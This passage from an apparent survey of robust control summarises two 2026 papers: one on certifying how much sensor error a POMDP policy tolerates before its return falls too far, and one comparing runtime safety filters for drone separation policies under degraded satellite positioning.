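The methods so far start from an amount of noise and calculate a limit on performance. *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations* (Kraske, Ho and colleagues, 2026) instead starts from how much return the designer will let the policy lose. Its algorithm, Robust Interval Search, finds the largest sensor error that keeps the loss within that amount.

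The error here is a change in the probabilities of observations. If δ is 0.05, a sensor that should be right 85% of the time may be right between 80% and 90% of the time. In the tiger puzzle, with 85% accuracy, listening until one side leads by two earns about 4.0 points per opened door after subtracting the penalties for listening. If the designer only requires the policy to break even, accuracy can fall to 79.3%, so the largest tolerable δ is about 0.057.

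A larger δ permits every error that a smaller one does, so the worst-case return cannot rise as δ grows. The algorithm can therefore search for δ by repeatedly halving the range that contains it, and ten halvings locate it to within 0.001.

The difficult part is calculating the worst case for each δ. Kraske and colleagues study two kinds of error. A fixed error has the same probabilities throughout the task, like a badly calibrated sensor, while a history-dependent error can change with what has happened so far. In their example, a rover measures the grain size and then the texture of some sand to decide whether it can cross. Large, angular grains would trap it. If the rover has correctly read the size as large, misreading the texture as smooth sends it into the sand. But if it has misread the size as small, the same mistake about texture sends it safely around. With a fixed error, the rover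 is equally likely to misread the texture in both cases, so some of its mistakes cancel. With a history-dependent error, it can misread the texture only when it has read the size correctly, and so end up in the sand in both cases.

A policy therefore tolerates at most as much history-dependent error as fixed error, so the history-dependent answer is a safe estimate for both. It is also easier to calculate, because the algorithm can find the worst error separately for each of the policy's finite number of memory settings, such as the current lead in the tiger puzzle. The computing time grows polynomially with the size of the problem, whereas for fixed errors it can grow exponentially.

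Unlike smoothing, this method can certify an endless task if later rewards are discounted. With exact calculations, it finds the true largest δ to within the chosen tolerance. The experiments instead used close approximations, on problems with up to tens of thousands of states. The method needs a complete list of states and their probabilities, which rules out most robots. Even if each of Duke Humanoid V2's 31 joints had only two positions, the robot would have more than two billion states.

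### Filters during operation

A runtime safety filter checks each decision as it happens, without retraining the policy. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (Zongo and Wei, 2026) compares two such filters for small drones with unreliable satellite positioning. In the simulation, about 65 drones per episode flew along crossing and merging routes. Once a second, a PPO policy trained with accurate positions chose whether each drone should slow down, hold its speed or speed up. Two drones less than 100 m apart counted as a near collision.

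An opponent could shift each position coordinate by up to 60·R metres and each speed by up to 2·R metres per second, where R is the severity of the disturbance, from 0 to 1. Given an assumed maximum severity, both filters calculate the most dangerous situation consistent with the readings. If the assumed maximum is 0.7, for example, each drone could be 42 m closer to the other along each coordinate than it appears.

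The first filter changes the policy's actions. It calculates a safety margin h from the distance between two drones and how fast they are approaching each other, then allows only actions for which

h(next step) ≥ 0.8 · h(now)

If h is positive at one step, the rule keeps it positive at the next, so h stays positive for an episode of any length. The rule applies in any state the drones reach, whereas a per-step certificate covers only states on the noise-free path. The guarantee requires h to be positive at the start, an allowed action to exist at every step, and the predictions of h to be correct.

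In the experiments, this filter made no measurable difference to the number of near collisions. There would have been none if its assumptions had held. An allowed action almost always existed, so another assumption must have failed. The filter predicts the next step as though the other drone holds its speed, but that drone is also making decisions. If h is already negative, the rule requires only that it recover by 20% per step. Zongo and Wei suggest that the filter, which plans one step ahead, also interrupted manoeuvres the policy had learned to carry out over several steps.

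The second filter gives the policy the most dangerous situation as its observation and leaves the choice of action to the policy. The table shows near collisions per episode, with an assumed maximum severity of 0.7:

| Severity R | No filter | Filtered observations |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.01 |
| 0.75 | 0.23 | 0.01 |
| 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.08 |

Near collisions fell from 0.24 to 0.02 per episode, averaged over all the severities tested. With accurate positions they rose from 0.02 to 0.08, but this is a rise from two to eight over 100 episodes, which could be chance.

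This filter has no guarantee, because its success depends on the policy responding well to the situation it receives. It also assumes the drones' headings are correct and needs a reasonable estimate of the maximum severity. An assumed maximum of 0.1 gave little protection once R reached 0.25, and a maximum of 1.0 caused false alarms when positioning was good. The filter probably makes drones slow down more often, but Zongo and Wei did not measure how much longer the flights took.
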